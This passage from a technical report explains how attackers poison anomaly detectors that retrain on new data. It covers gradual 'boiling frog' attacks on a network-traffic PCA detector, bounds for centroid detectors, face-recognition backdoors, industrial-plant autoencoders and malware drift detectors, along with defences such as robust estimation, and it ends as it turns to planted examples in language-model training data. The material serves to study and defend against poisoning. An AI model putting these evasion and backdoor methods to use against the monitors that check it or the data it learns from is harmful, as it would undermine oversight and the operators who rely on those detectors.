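*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a thesis by one of the same researchers, gives slightly different figures of 3.67% on clean data and 28% after a 10% rise. For each amount of added traffic, the researchers simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each five-minute interval of the following week, about 290,000 floods in total. Without poisoning, only two flows, both between Chicago and Los Angeles, were very vulnerable, so an attacker targeting any other flow would have needed luck to succeed.

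A different threshold would not have solved the problem. As the added traffic increased, the scores of floods and ordinary traffic increasingly overlapped, and at a 20% rise the detector performed close to chance at any threshold.

These tests used real traffic, but the floods were artificial and all the same size, even though a volume that is extreme on a quiet flow might be normal on a busy one. Nelson also chose the two weeks in which the detector missed the fewest floods. Over the full six months of Abilene data, the detector often performed poorly even without poisoning. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already found, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, that PCA was hard to tune on Abilene and another backbone. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much poisoning damages a working detector than of how well this one would work in practice.

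### Why small steps succeed

A sudden 10% rise might attract attention, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tested slower attacks. An attacker who added enough traffic to raise the volume by 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of evading the detector. They called this kind of gradual manipulation a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will let itself be boiled if the water heats slowly enough.

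Before each refit, the operator discarded every measurement that the detector had flagged, which gave it some protection. But the detector flagged measurements by comparing them with last week's patterns, and whatever it accepted became part of next week's baseline. For example, a simpler detector that accepts anything within 10% of last week's level would flag a sudden rise of 16%. Three weekly rises of 5% would reach about the same level without an alert, because each starts from a level that the detector has already accepted.

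On the Abilene network, the accepted traffic also varied more, which widened the range the detector treated as normal as well as shifting it. For some simpler baselines, researchers can calculate how far such steps can move the baseline, but the evidence for this detector comes from experiments.

Nelson reports that when traffic grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. At 15% a week, it rejected much more at first, but after a month the rejected share had fallen to about 5%, because enough of the added traffic had already entered the baseline.

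According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, an abstract the group published in 2009, slow attacks need significantly less added traffic and only moderately more time. Whether they need less traffic depends on whether one counts the weekly increase or the total. Nelson's results suggest that an attacker with a single week must raise traffic by about 18% to evade the detector half the time. Three weekly rises of 5%, if they compound, end about 16% above the starting level. Over the three weeks the attacker sends more extra traffic in total, but no single week stands out.

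The two results are not fully comparable because the slow attacks ran on simulated traffic. The real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector was unreliable over long periods, so the researchers generated data with daily and weekly cycles but no long-term change. Nelson argues that these conditions were ideal for the detector and that it would probably do worse on real traffic. This is plausible, though real fluctuations might also interfere with an attacker's plans. The researchers did not show that a three-week attack would succeed at the same rate on a live network.

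A similar attack worked on systems that estimate the delay between two computers by giving every computer a position on a virtual map. Earlier researchers had protected these systems by filtering out unusual reports. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) showed that gradual manipulation defeated the filters and caused more disruption than the attacks the filters were built to stop. They concluded that outlier detection alone could not secure such systems.

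### ANTIDOTE and robust estimation

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, proposed a detector that poisoning affects less. ANTIDOTE still looks for a few main patterns, but it measures variation differently. Ordinary PCA uses the variance, which squares each distance from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |*x* − median of all *x*|.

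The MAD is the median of how far each value is from the data's median. Multiplying it by about 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. An attacker has to control half of the data to push the MAD as high as they like, and no measure of spread requires a larger share.

When the insurer used a mean and standard deviation as its baseline, three days of heavy fraud in the reference data were enough to let a fourth, with an average claim of €2,000, pass. Suppose it uses the median and rescaled MAD instead. If the other days follow a bell curve, the median is about €1,208 and the rescaled MAD about €69. The threshold is then a little over €1,400, and the fourth day of fraud raises an alert.

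ANTIDOTE also replaces the rule for setting the threshold. The original rule assumed that the unexplained part of the traffic followed a bell curve, but large values were more common than a bell curve predicts. With the robust patterns, the original rule would have flagged far too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE uses the median and the MAD to fit a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large values.

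For any given amount of added traffic, floods evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as they evaded the original detector. After a 10% rise, that would be about 14% of floods instead of 28%. This is a large improvement, but still several times the rate on clean data. The difference was greater over several weeks:

| Weekly growth in traffic | Floods missed by the original detector | Floods missed by ANTIDOTE |
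|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 50% after ten weeks | under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | peaks after a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | over 70% after three weeks | peaks after a few weeks, then falls |

ANTIDOTE did better against the two faster attacks because its baseline moved less. The added traffic looked more abnormal as it grew, so ANTIDOTE rejected more of it and the attacks lost their effect. The slowest attacks did not trigger this increase in rejections. ANTIDOTE rejected only about 9% of their traffic, and its false negative rate rose slowly, though it seemed to level off eventually.

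On clean data, ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than the original detector, a loss Nelson calls insignificant. It outperformed the original when the added traffic raised the volume by only 5%. ANTIDOTE requires a more complicated calculation because there is generally no efficient way to find its patterns exactly, so the program has to search for approximate ones.

Robust estimation can also be slow to adjust to real change. If the price of car parts jumps by 15%, the insurer's mean begins to move the next day, but its median stays near the old level until about half of the thirty days reflect the new price. The tests on simulated traffic could not measure this delay because that traffic had no long-term change.

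The attacks were also designed for the original detector. In one version, the attacker knew the traffic on every link and could calculate a nearly ideal way to mislead ordinary PCA. This was the most effective attack on the original detector and the least effective on ANTIDOTE, presumably because nobody had adapted it to ANTIDOTE. Nelson does not identify the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE. He thinks it unlikely that any attack would make the detector useless, but the rates were measured using attackers who did not know about the defence.

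### What the attacker needs

The attacker in these experiments controls one point where traffic enters the network, either through a compromised router or through customers' computers connected there. They can add traffic but cannot delay or remove anyone else's, and cannot falsify the operator's measurements. They know the operator uses a PCA detector, and must choose their target at least a week in advance.

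The results above assume the attacker also sees the current volume of traffic at their own entry point. Attackers with no such information did worse. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, increased the false negative rate to 38% with a 10% rise in traffic and to more than 90% with larger rises. Nobody could have that knowledge, so Nelson treats this case as an upper limit. He also expects an operator would notice a 30% rise.

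These requirements are modest for an attacker who already controls a router, and none involves breaking into the detector or its stored data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* argues more generally that attackers usually cannot reach a machine learning system's existing training database but may be able to supply new training data. Regular retraining gives them repeated opportunities to do so. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) demonstrated that neural networks retrained on sensor data from industrial plants can also be poisoned, so the weakness is not limited to PCA.

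### AI pipelines that retrain on incoming data

Many AI systems, including the one in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, update their baseline only with data that pass their checks. The traffic detector followed the same rule and still missed half the floods after three weeks. GATE excludes days on which the model performed badly, but that would not have helped here, because the added traffic did no visible harm until the flood arrived.

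These percentages are specific to this network, and an AI developer shouldn't expect a 10% change in training data to have the same effect. It is more useful to ask how much of a baseline one person can supply. In a training set with millions of contributors, one person's share may be tiny. But if a company keeps a separate baseline for each customer, as it might to detect contextual anomalies, each customer supplies all the data for their own. Robust estimation cannot help there, because it relies on most of the data being free of manipulation.

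ANTIDOTE also depends on the attack changing the measured quantities. A developer could apply the same methods to document length or the number of documents from each source, but a few planted documents might leave both unchanged.

As with GATE, keeping a fixed reference alongside the rolling one would reveal a slow rise in traffic. At 2% a week, traffic is about 22% higher after ten weeks. Under the NSA guidance's rule of thumb that slow change suggests drift, this rise would look like ordinary growth, so it would help to know where it occurred. Ordinary growth would probably affect much of the network, while the added traffic in these experiments followed a single flow.

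## How far an attacker can move a simple baseline

The Abilene experiments measured how badly one detector failed under particular attacks, but a cleverer attacker might have done more damage. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010; final journal version, 2012) calculates the worst case for a simpler detector, whose baseline is an average. Engineers have used this type of detector on network traffic, wireless sensors and the vibrations of jet engines.

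The detector treats each input as a point in space, with one coordinate for each number that describes the input. Its baseline is the centre, the average of *n* reference points, and an input's anomaly score is its distance from the centre. The detector accepts every input within a radius *r* of the centre and flags the rest. In one dimension, this is almost the insurer's check, with a centre of €1,200 and a radius of €180. The accepted inputs fill a circle in two dimensions and a ball in three or more.

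The detector updates the centre whenever it accepts an input. It discards flagged inputs and never changes the radius. Kloft and Laskov consider a fixed radius realistic because operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and a self-adjusting radius would give attackers something else to poison.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular input that lies outside the ball. If that input is 3*r* from the centre, the centre has to move 2*r* towards it. The attacker can add inputs but can't change or delete anyone else's. They also know where the centre is at every moment, which is plausible because anyone who can observe the same traffic can estimate its average.

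### A detector that keeps all its data

Because the detector discards anything beyond *r*, a hostile point has the most effect when it lies exactly at the edge of the ball, in the direction of the attacker's goal. Suppose that the detector keeps every point it accepts, and that no normal data arrive during the attack. The first hostile point is one of *n* + 1 points in the average, so it moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1). The next moves it by *r*/(*n* + 2), because the average now contains another point. After *i* hostile points, the centre has moved by

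*r* × (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)) ≤ *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* and *n* + *i*.

Rearranging the formula shows that an attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points to move the centre by *D* radii, where e is about 2.718. With *n* = 1,000 and a shift of 2*r*, that is about 6,400 points. Each further radius multiplies the total number of points in the average by 2.718, so the first radius takes about 1,700 points, the second another 4,700 and the third another 12,700. Nelson and Anthony Joseph obtained this result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later proved it in a different way.

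### A detector that forgets

Kloft and Laskov thought this reassuring result had little practical use, because a detector that remembers everything adjusts more and more slowly to real change. They therefore studied detectors with a fixed *n*, in which each new point displaces an old one. The simplest update rule, average-out, removes one point's worth of the current average instead of any particular point. For a new point *x* and centre *c*, it is

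new *c* = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*.

A hostile point at the edge of the ball now moves the centre by *r*/*n*, however many came before it. After *i* points the centre has moved by *r* × *i*/*n*, so moving it by 2*r* takes 2,000 points instead of 6,400. Removing a random point gives the same result on average.

A rolling window, which removes the oldest point, is even easier to move. Kloft and Laskov treat it as similar to average-out. In the long run, the shift grows in proportion to *i*/*n* under both rules, but about twice as fast with a rolling window. The average of a window lags half a window behind the newest points, so if each hostile point lies *r* ahead of the average, the attacker moves the average by *r* every *n*/2 points.

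| Shift of the centre | Hostile points needed if all data are kept | With average-out | With a rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1,700 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 2*r* | 6,400 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 3*r* | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 5*r* | 147,400 | 5,000 | 2,700 |

All the figures are for *n* = 1,000. The rolling-window figures follow from Kloft and Laskov's update formula but do not appear in their paper. They assume that the original points leave the window in no particular order.

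### What forgetting is for

Suppose normal traffic changes by an amount small enough that the detector still accepts it. With average-out and *n* = 1,000, the centre gets halfway to the new level after about 700 points, no matter how long the detector has been running. If the detector keeps all its data, getting halfway takes as many new points as it has already seen, so a detector that has seen a million points needs another million. At that stage it is extremely hard to poison, but it also adapts very little to real changes in traffic.

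With average-out, an attacker can move the centre by at most *r*/*n* per point, and the centre can follow steady drift in normal data no faster than that. If the data drift faster, the centre falls behind, and once it trails by more than *r*, the detector rejects the new data and stops adapting. Doubling *n* halves both limits. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large *n* as a compromise, but how large it can be depends on how fast the real data change, which an operator has to find out separately.

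### An attacker who supplies only part of the data

So far, all the new data have come from the attacker. Normally other people's data arrive too, and they pull the centre back. Let ν (the Greek letter nu) be the attacker's share of the incoming points, and suppose the centre has already moved by *D* radii. With average-out, each hostile point moves it another 1/*n* radii outwards. Each normal point moves it back by *D*/*n* on average, because normal points are still scattered around the original centre. The further the centre has moved, the harder normal data pull. The two effects balance when

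ν = (1 − ν) × *D*, so *D* = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can shift the centre by about 0.05*r*, one with 20% by 0.25*r*, and one with half the traffic by *r*. A shift of 2*r* requires two-thirds of the traffic. These limits apply to the average shift and do not rise with time. With *n* = 1,000 and a 5% share, the centre has moved 94% of the way to its limit after 3,000 points, normal and hostile combined.

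When the attacker's share is fixed, the limit does not depend on *n*, so forgetting affects only how soon the attacker reaches it. A small *n* still carries some risk, because the centre fluctuates more and might drift far enough by chance.

Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one for a detector that keeps every input. But it sets no limit when each customer has a separate baseline, because a hostile customer then supplies all of the inputs to their own baseline.

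### Halting updates when false alarms rise

The calculation above assumes that the detector accepts every normal point. But as the ball moves, normal points on the side it is moving away from begin to fall outside it. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back. The attacker's share of the accepted data rises, the centre moves further, and the detector discards still more normal points.

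Kloft and Laskov's safeguard is to measure the false positive rate on data known to be good. If it exceeds a limit α (alpha), the operator halts the updates and restores an earlier, safe centre. Until that happens, the detector rejects at most a fraction α of normal points. This helps the attacker in two ways, both limited:

- Fewer normal points pull the centre back, but at least a fraction 1 − α of them still do.
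- The rejected points tend to lie on the side away from the attacker's goal, so the average of those that remain shifts towards it. Since no normal point lies more than *r* from the original centre, losing a fraction α of them adds at most α radii to the attacker's push.

Balancing the push and the pull as before gives

*D* ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

When α = 0, this equals the earlier limit. With a 5% share, the limit rises from 0.053 radii at α = 0 to 0.058 at α = 0.5% and 0.108 at α = 5%. The last figure is about twice the first, so the safeguard helps much only if the operator tolerates very few false alarms. The proof also assumes that normal data are symmetric around the original centre along the direction of the attack. Otherwise, restoring the old centre might help the attacker.

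Halting has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Like an attack, real drift moves the centre away from the old known-good data, so it can trigger a halt and restore an outdated baseline. Replacing the known-good data with newer data avoids this, but then someone has to verify that the newer data are good. An attacker might also trigger halts deliberately to stop the baseline from adapting.

### Tests on web traffic

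Kloft and Laskov sampled 2,950 web requests from ten days of traffic they recorded at a German research institute. For attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 known exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defences. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, which gives almost 17 million possible coordinates.

In one test, the attacker supplied all the new data to a detector with *n* = 250 reference points. The detector used nearest-out, which removes the old point most similar to the new one. Kloft and Laskov chose this rule because they considered the others trivial to attack. For every exploit, the attacker succeeded after replacing between 2% and 35% of the points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The centre moved at about half the speed calculated for average-out, probably because real requests can only approximate the ideal hostile points.

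The attacks needed so few requests because the exploits were already close to normal. In a later test with *n* = 1,000, they lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the ball. At that distance, keeping every past point adds hardly any protection, since moving the centre by 0.18*r* then takes about 197 points, compared with 180 under average-out. The large difference between 2,000 and 6,400 points applies to attacks that look very unlike normal traffic, which a detector would probably also catch by other means.

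Limiting the attacker's share helped more. From the distances, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. They then simulated attacks with the furthest and the nearest exploit:

| Exploit | Share needed according to the formula | Attack failed with | Attack succeeded with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest from normal | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |
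| Nearest to normal | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |

The simulation agrees impressively well with the theory, but it drew its normal requests at random from a fixed pool. The normal data therefore didn't drift, which guaranteed that the theory's main assumption about it held.

Kloft and Laskov suggest that sending 5% to 20% of a highly visible site's traffic would be prohibitively expensive for an attacker. That is plausible for a large site, but the institute whose traffic they recorded received only about 14,500 requests a day. To account for 15.2% of the total, an attacker would have had to add about 2,600 requests a day, or fewer than two a minute. Limiting the attacker's share of traffic therefore protects a busy site's baseline much better than a quiet site's, unless the operator also limits how much any one source can contribute.

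The test of the safeguard is less convincing. Kloft and Laskov chose a limit of 0.5% on false positives because normal operation would rarely exceed it. They measured the rate on only 500 held-out requests, so the limit is two or three requests, and a single unusual one could decide whether updates stop. For real systems, they propose holding back new data, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to estimate the rate reliably, but this also delays the baseline's response to real change. The safeguard also doesn't rule out the successful attack with a 16% share. With α = 0.5%, the formula implies that this attacker could achieve a shift of almost 0.20 radii, and the exploit needed 0.18.

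### High-dimensional data and learned features

The limits for average-out do not depend on the number of dimensions, but the behaviour of nearest-out does. In simulations with 100 reference points, nearest-out was about as hard to move in a few dimensions as a detector that keeps everything, but in 100 dimensions it was easier to move than average-out. A new hostile point will often displace an earlier one, and the attacker gains little if the two are close together. In many dimensions, however, even the nearest neighbours are far apart. By Kloft and Laskov's rough estimate, the distance between them is *r* × *n*^(−1/*d*), where *r* is the radius, *n* the number of points and *d* the number of dimensions. With 100 points, this is a tenth of the radius in two dimensions and 95% of it in 100.

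False alarms may also be a weaker warning of an attack in many dimensions. On a line, moving the centre soon puts some normal points outside the radius *r*, so the detector flags them. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most normal points differ from the centre in directions unrelated to the attack. If they lie 0.6*r* from the centre and the centre moves 0.5*r* at right angles to them, their distance grows only to 0.78*r* by Pythagoras' theorem, and the detector still accepts them all.

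Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, found something similar with learned features, the coordinates that a neural network computes from raw data. They studied face recognition systems that store a few images of the user and add new ones after successful logins, to keep up with changes such as ageing or a new beard. One such system was a centroid detector that started with ten images and added every image it accepted. In simulations of 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, after at most ten altered images of the attacker had entered the baseline, the system accepted at least half of the attacker's ordinary images in 77% to 97% of pairs, depending on the network. The attacker had a photograph of the victim and knew the network and the update rule. When the attacker did not know the network, the success rate fell to around 15%.

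The system rejected the victim's own images hardly more often than before, so a rule to halt when false alarms rise would probably not have been triggered. Lovisotto and colleagues add that a biometric system has no spare set of known-good images for measuring false alarms. Normal images didn't dilute the attack either, since none arrived between the hostile ones and the attacker's share was therefore 100% while the attack lasted. Keeping all the data also gives little protection when *n* is 10, because the logarithmic formula then allows a shift of 0.69*r* after only ten points.

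A version that compared each new image with the most similar stored one was even weaker. A single hostile image was enough in 38% to 61% of pairs. A nearest-neighbour baseline immediately accepts anything close to a newly stored point, whereas an average dilutes the effect of each new point.

A baseline that discards old inputs may be easier to move, but the legitimate user is more likely to notice. In an earlier study that Lovisotto and colleagues discuss, the system began with five images and discarded old ones as new ones arrived. After five hostile images, it rejected the victim more than 40% of the time, because the attacker's images had replaced the victim's.

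Lovisotto and colleagues proposed checking the direction of updates instead of the false alarm rate. Hostile images pull the centre towards the attacker's face, while ordinary variation tends to pull it in different directions. A check on consecutive updates detected over 99% of attacks by the second hostile image. At the threshold they used, it also flagged about 5% to 8% of legitimate pairs of updates, and 11% to 15% when the user was wearing glasses or sunglasses. Since attacks are rare, nearly all its alerts would be false. That may be acceptable if the system does not learn from the flagged images but still lets the user in. The simulated attackers did not know about the check, and one who varied the direction of the images might do better.

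Some of Kloft and Laskov's other assumptions are doubtful for learned features. Normal data may form several clusters, and a ball large enough to contain them all also accepts the empty space between them. The proof for the halting rule requires features to be symmetric around the centre, but features computed by a nonlinear function may not be. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge this and report that the formulas were accurate in practice, but their poisoning tests used a linear comparison, so the results are weak evidence for nonlinear features. If a developer retrains the network that computes the features, the coordinates change, and a limit on the movement of the old centre no longer applies.

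The theory assumes the attacker can place a point anywhere in the ball, even if no real input has that point's features. This overestimates what the attacker can do, which is the safer error in a security analysis.

More recent work has tried to extend such guarantees to other learning systems. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) write in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that earlier guarantees mostly covered attackers who poison a dataset once, before training begins. They developed a method for finding guarantees against attackers who watch the model and adapt after every update, as someone might when a company trains a language model on user feedback. Kloft and Laskov's attacker could also adapt this way, but their proof covered only the centroid detector. Bose and colleagues obtained limits for simple linear classifiers and for a running average with an update rule much like average-out.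 They leave more complicated models to future work.

They also use the limits to tune a system's defences, weighing its performance on clean data against the worst an attacker could do. In one example, they pull a running average towards a fixed point. If this pull is a quarter as strong as that of new data, the average moves only 80% as far as any lasting change in the data, whether an attacker or real drift caused it.

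## Plant sensors and malware classifiers: two cases where manipulation proved harder

Small steps defeated the traffic detector, and they can move an averaged baseline any distance if the attacker supplies all the new data. In both cases, each false value only had to resemble recent ones. The attack should be harder if the value must also agree with other measurements or deceive a second model. Researchers have tested this in industrial plants, where physical laws link the sensors, and in malware detection, where a second model looks for unfamiliar files.

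### A baseline that reproduces its input

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If it trains only on normal data, it rebuilds normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. The trained network is the baseline, and the anomaly score is the reproduction error, which is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version.

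In a water plant, an autoencoder's input might be the last 20 readings from each of four sources: a tank's level, inflow, inlet valve and pump. To rebuild these 80 numbers from a smaller set, the network has to use the relations between them, such as the level rising when the valve is open and the pump is off. If the reported level rises while the valve is shut, the network reproduces it badly, even if the level itself is ordinary. An autoencoder can therefore detect some contextual anomalies without a separate baseline for each context.

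### A water plant that seemed to resist

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether gradual manipulation could hide attacks from autoencoders that an operator keeps retraining. The data came from SWaT, a small water treatment plant that a Singapore university built for security research. They contain 51 sensor and equipment values for every second of seven normal days and four days that included 36 attacks in total. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten attacks that falsified a sensor's readings. In one, the falsified water level rose by 1 mm a second, which could make the controller run the tank dry and damage a pump.

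The attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when the operator would retrain it. But the controller and the detector received the same false readings, so the attacker could not mislead one while sending normal readings to the other. The operator retrained the detector only on data that had raised no alert. The manipulation also failed if it made the detector raise false alarms on normal data.

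Kravchik and Shabtai could hide only four of the ten attacks, and only after shrinking them to between about a third and 70% of their original size. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. They could not hide the other six, even when those attacks were smaller than the four that succeeded. Simple changes to the detector then exposed all four. Adding two related sensors to the model exposed three of them, and halving the threshold from 20% of a sensor's normal range to 10% exposed the fourth.

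They concluded that these detectors were more robust than neural networks that classify images or malware, and suggested two reasons. Physical laws tie the signals together, so an attacker can't easily make the network accept a large false reading without spoiling its predictions for normal data. The networks were also small, with few parameters that poisoning could change without side effects. The tests with added sensors support the physical explanation. The evidence that size matters is weaker, since Kravchik and Shabtai also tried networks with different numbers and sizes of layers and found that this made little difference to poisoning.

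### How far the later study changes the result

Kravchik and Shabtai soon took a more cautious view. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, which they wrote with Battista Biggio, credits the detectors only with "a certain inherent robustness". The extended version, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), keeps that phrase but reports many more successful attacks.

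The extended study covers seven of the ten SWaT attacks, all on tank levels. The researchers hid all seven from a detector that examined two consecutive readings at a time by adding one to eleven sequences of false readings to the training data. When the detector examined ten or more readings at a time, there was only one attack that neither of their methods could hide. They also hid attacks in data from two water distribution systems, one real and one simulated.

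Adding related sensors no longer gave reliable protection. In two of the attacks, one or two false sequences were enough to poison the detector, even though it used the same four signals that had prevented poisoning in the first study.

The reversal has no single clear cause. The two studies differed in details of the network and its training, and also in the attacks they tested. The first used the recorded attacks, some of which were far outside the normal range. The later one applied similar falsifications to normal data, because the researchers did not know the true water levels during the recorded attacks. None of these changes was larger than the sensor's full normal range, so very large falsifications may still be hard to hide. The later network also had a fixed limit on its output, so no amount of poisoning could make it reproduce values beyond that limit.

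Recorded data are also a limited test because they do not change in response to an attack. In a working plant, the controller responds to a false reading, which changes other signals. Kravchik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, with four attacks designed to force a shutdown. Without poisoning, the attacks raised between 73 and 349 alerts. After poisoning with four to eleven false sequences, three of the attacks raised no alerts, and the fourth raised 71 just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

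These successes took much more preparation. The false readings could shut the plant down too early or disturb other signals enough to raise an alert, so the researchers had to train models on simulator data to predict how the plant would respond. One of their two poisoning methods was too erratic to use on the simulator, and both were too slow to calculate false readings in real time. An attacker who could not test the attack on a copy of the plant would presumably do worse.

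The extended study largely undermines the claim that autoencoders resist poisoning by themselves. Kravchik and colleagues still see some robustness because many attacks needed more false data than the original training set contained. That was true of many tests on artificial signals, but in the water plant a handful of false sequences was often enough. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a running plant is hard to manipulate without detailed knowledge of how it responds.

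### Two detectors at once

Kravchik and colleagues also tested a pair of autoencoders on artificial signals. One examined two readings at a time, the other examined 22, and either could raise an alert. The table shows how many false sequences the attacker needed.

| Size of the change, as a share of the normal range | Short detector alone | Long detector alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 3 | 12 |
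| 50% | 8 | 5 | 62 |

Deceiving both detectors took more false data than deceiving each separately, and the difference grew quickly with the size of the attack. But the attacker still succeeded. A pair of detectors also produces more false alarms than either one alone, unless both always make the same mistakes.

Attacks were harder against a detector the attacker did not expect. False data prepared for an autoencoder failed against a different type of neural network in all 70 combinations of settings the researchers tried. The data still reduced the second network's error by a similar amount, but not enough to avoid an alert. It is therefore doubtful that an unfamiliar design would stop an attacker who can keep adding data.

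### When physical consistency protects a baseline

A detector that receives several related signals does not necessarily check that they agree. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) examined four published detectors for industrial plants, none based on deep learning. They looked at whether false readings, to go undetected, had to agree with other sensors, follow plausibly from earlier readings, and have the usual statistical properties such as mean and noise. Three detectors missed simple falsifications that broke the plant's physical rules and could have been noticed by a human operator. In some tests, replacing readings with a constant value reduced recall to zero. Erba and Tippenhauer attribute the fourth detector's resistance to the properties it checked.

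Their attacker could falsify data on its way from the controller to the detector, while the controller still received the true values. This gives an attacker more power than controlling one sensor does, so the protection depends on which signals the attacker can reach as well as on what the detector has learned.

An explicit calculation can be harder to poison than a learned relation. Suppose an attacker makes a tank's reported level fall behind the true level by 1 cm an hour. No single hour looks unusual. But if the tank's floor area is 2 m², after a day the flow meters will have recorded 480 litres that the reported level does not account for. Retraining cannot hide this gap, because the tank's floor area does not change. However, a flow meter that reads 1% too high at 1,000 litres an hour would add 240 litres to the gap in a day, so the operator has to allow for that error or recalibrate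 the meters.

The comparison also requires signals that the attacker does not control. Kravchik and colleagues warn that duplicate sensors protect against faults but not against targeted attacks, because they usually share a location, physical protection and a supplier. A duplicate level sensor beside the first may therefore add less security than a flow meter elsewhere in the plant.

### A drift detector beside a malware classifier

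Malware changes over time, so a classifier trained on old files gradually becomes less accurate. A drift detector looks for new files that differ from the training data, since the classifier is more likely to be wrong about them. It can send those files to human analysts even when the classifier has labelled them harmless.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on both models together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In most tests, an attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the file was not among the 500 most unusual, which analysts would inspect. One month of test data contained about 6,200 Windows files or 4,100 Android apps, so analysts would have inspected about 8% of the Windows files or 12% of the Android apps. Attacks would be easier if there were fewer analysts.

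The study covered two drift detectors. CADE is essentially a centroid detector with learned features. Its autoencoder also learns to place harmless files and malware in separate clusters, and CADE then measures how far a new file lies from the centre of each. Transcendent draws a boundary between the two classes and treats a file as typical if it lies far enough from that boundary.

The attacker knew a tenth of the training files and built substitute models to prepare the attacks. They could add features to a file but not remove any, and for Windows files they could change only 17 of 2,381 features without risking damage to the program. Yang and colleagues looked for a single alteration that would work on all malware. Against the classifier alone, evasion was very effective:

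| | Malware labelled harmless, smallest alteration | Malware labelled harmless, largest alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Windows files | 78–79% | 96–100% |
| Android apps | 71–72% | 95–99% |

The ranges cover three different substitute models.

When CADE was also in use, a larger alteration could reduce the attacker's overall success. A file evades the classifier if it crosses to the harmless side of a boundary, however far it goes, but to evade CADE it has to end up near harmless files. A large alteration can carry it past the boundary into a region with no known files. For Android apps, letting the attacker change 100 features instead of 50 lowered the overall success rate with two of the three substitute models. The rate could rise again when the attacker had more features to choose from.

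When Transcendent used the autoencoder's features, it was less sensitive to this problem, because it can treat a file far beyond the boundary as typical even if the file resembles no known file. It was much easier to evade when it used the classifier's internal features, at least for Windows files. The second check then relied on largely the same information as the first.

### Poisoning both models

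In the poisoning tests, the attacker supplied harmless programs containing a pattern and later added the same pattern to malware. The defender labelled the harmless programs correctly and retrained both models on them. After retraining on 100 such programs, about 0.3% of the training set, the classifier for Windows files labelled 87% to 100% of the malware with the pattern as harmless. With 500 programs, the classifier for Android apps mislabelled more than 99%.

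The plant's operator discarded flagged data, whereas the malware defender added the most unusual files to the training set because they contain the most information about drift. An attacker's programs could therefore enter the training data because they looked unusual. Yang and colleagues assumed that all the added files came from the attacker, although in practice genuine new files would also be candidates.

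Adding more poisoned files did not always help the attack against both models. CADE's autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct to reproduce them, and space near the centre of the harmless cluster is limited. Yang and colleagues argue that it therefore moves files with the pattern outwards, where they look unusual. In one set of Windows tests, raising the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled the average distance from the centre, from 1.15 to 2.33.

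This explanation fits small autoencoders better than large ones. When CADE's autoencoder compressed Windows files to 128 numbers instead of eight, the same increase in poisoning brought the malware slightly closer to the centre with all three substitute models. A larger autoencoder may reproduce files more accurately, but it also seems easier to poison.

### An attacker who prepares for both

The malware results probably overstate how hard it is to deceive the two models together. Yang and colleagues prepared each alteration against a substitute for either the classifier or the autoencoder, but not both. An attacker targeting both could reject alterations that moved a file too far from the harmless cluster. They could also make smaller changes or supply fewer poisoned programs, since excessive changes and poisoning helped expose the attacks. They would still have to find an alteration that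 worked against both models, which may not always exist with only 17 features to change.

In the plant experiments, the attacker had prepared for every detector in use. The pair of autoencoders made the attack harder but did not stop it. Measurements the attacker cannot alter are a stronger defense, because someone who controls only the level sensor cannot change what a flow meter records. If the operator retrains an autoencoder on the false readings, it can still learn to accept the mismatch between the two instruments, so the operator needs to compare them using a rule that retraining does not change.

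## Screening training data for planted examples, and the 2025 government guidance

A plant operator can check a tank's level against a flow meter that the attacker does not control, but a developer who trains a language model on web text rarely has an independent measurement like this. The developer can usually examine only the text and the record of where it came from. In *AI Data Security*, the NSA and its partner agencies recommend checking both.

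### What the agencies recommend

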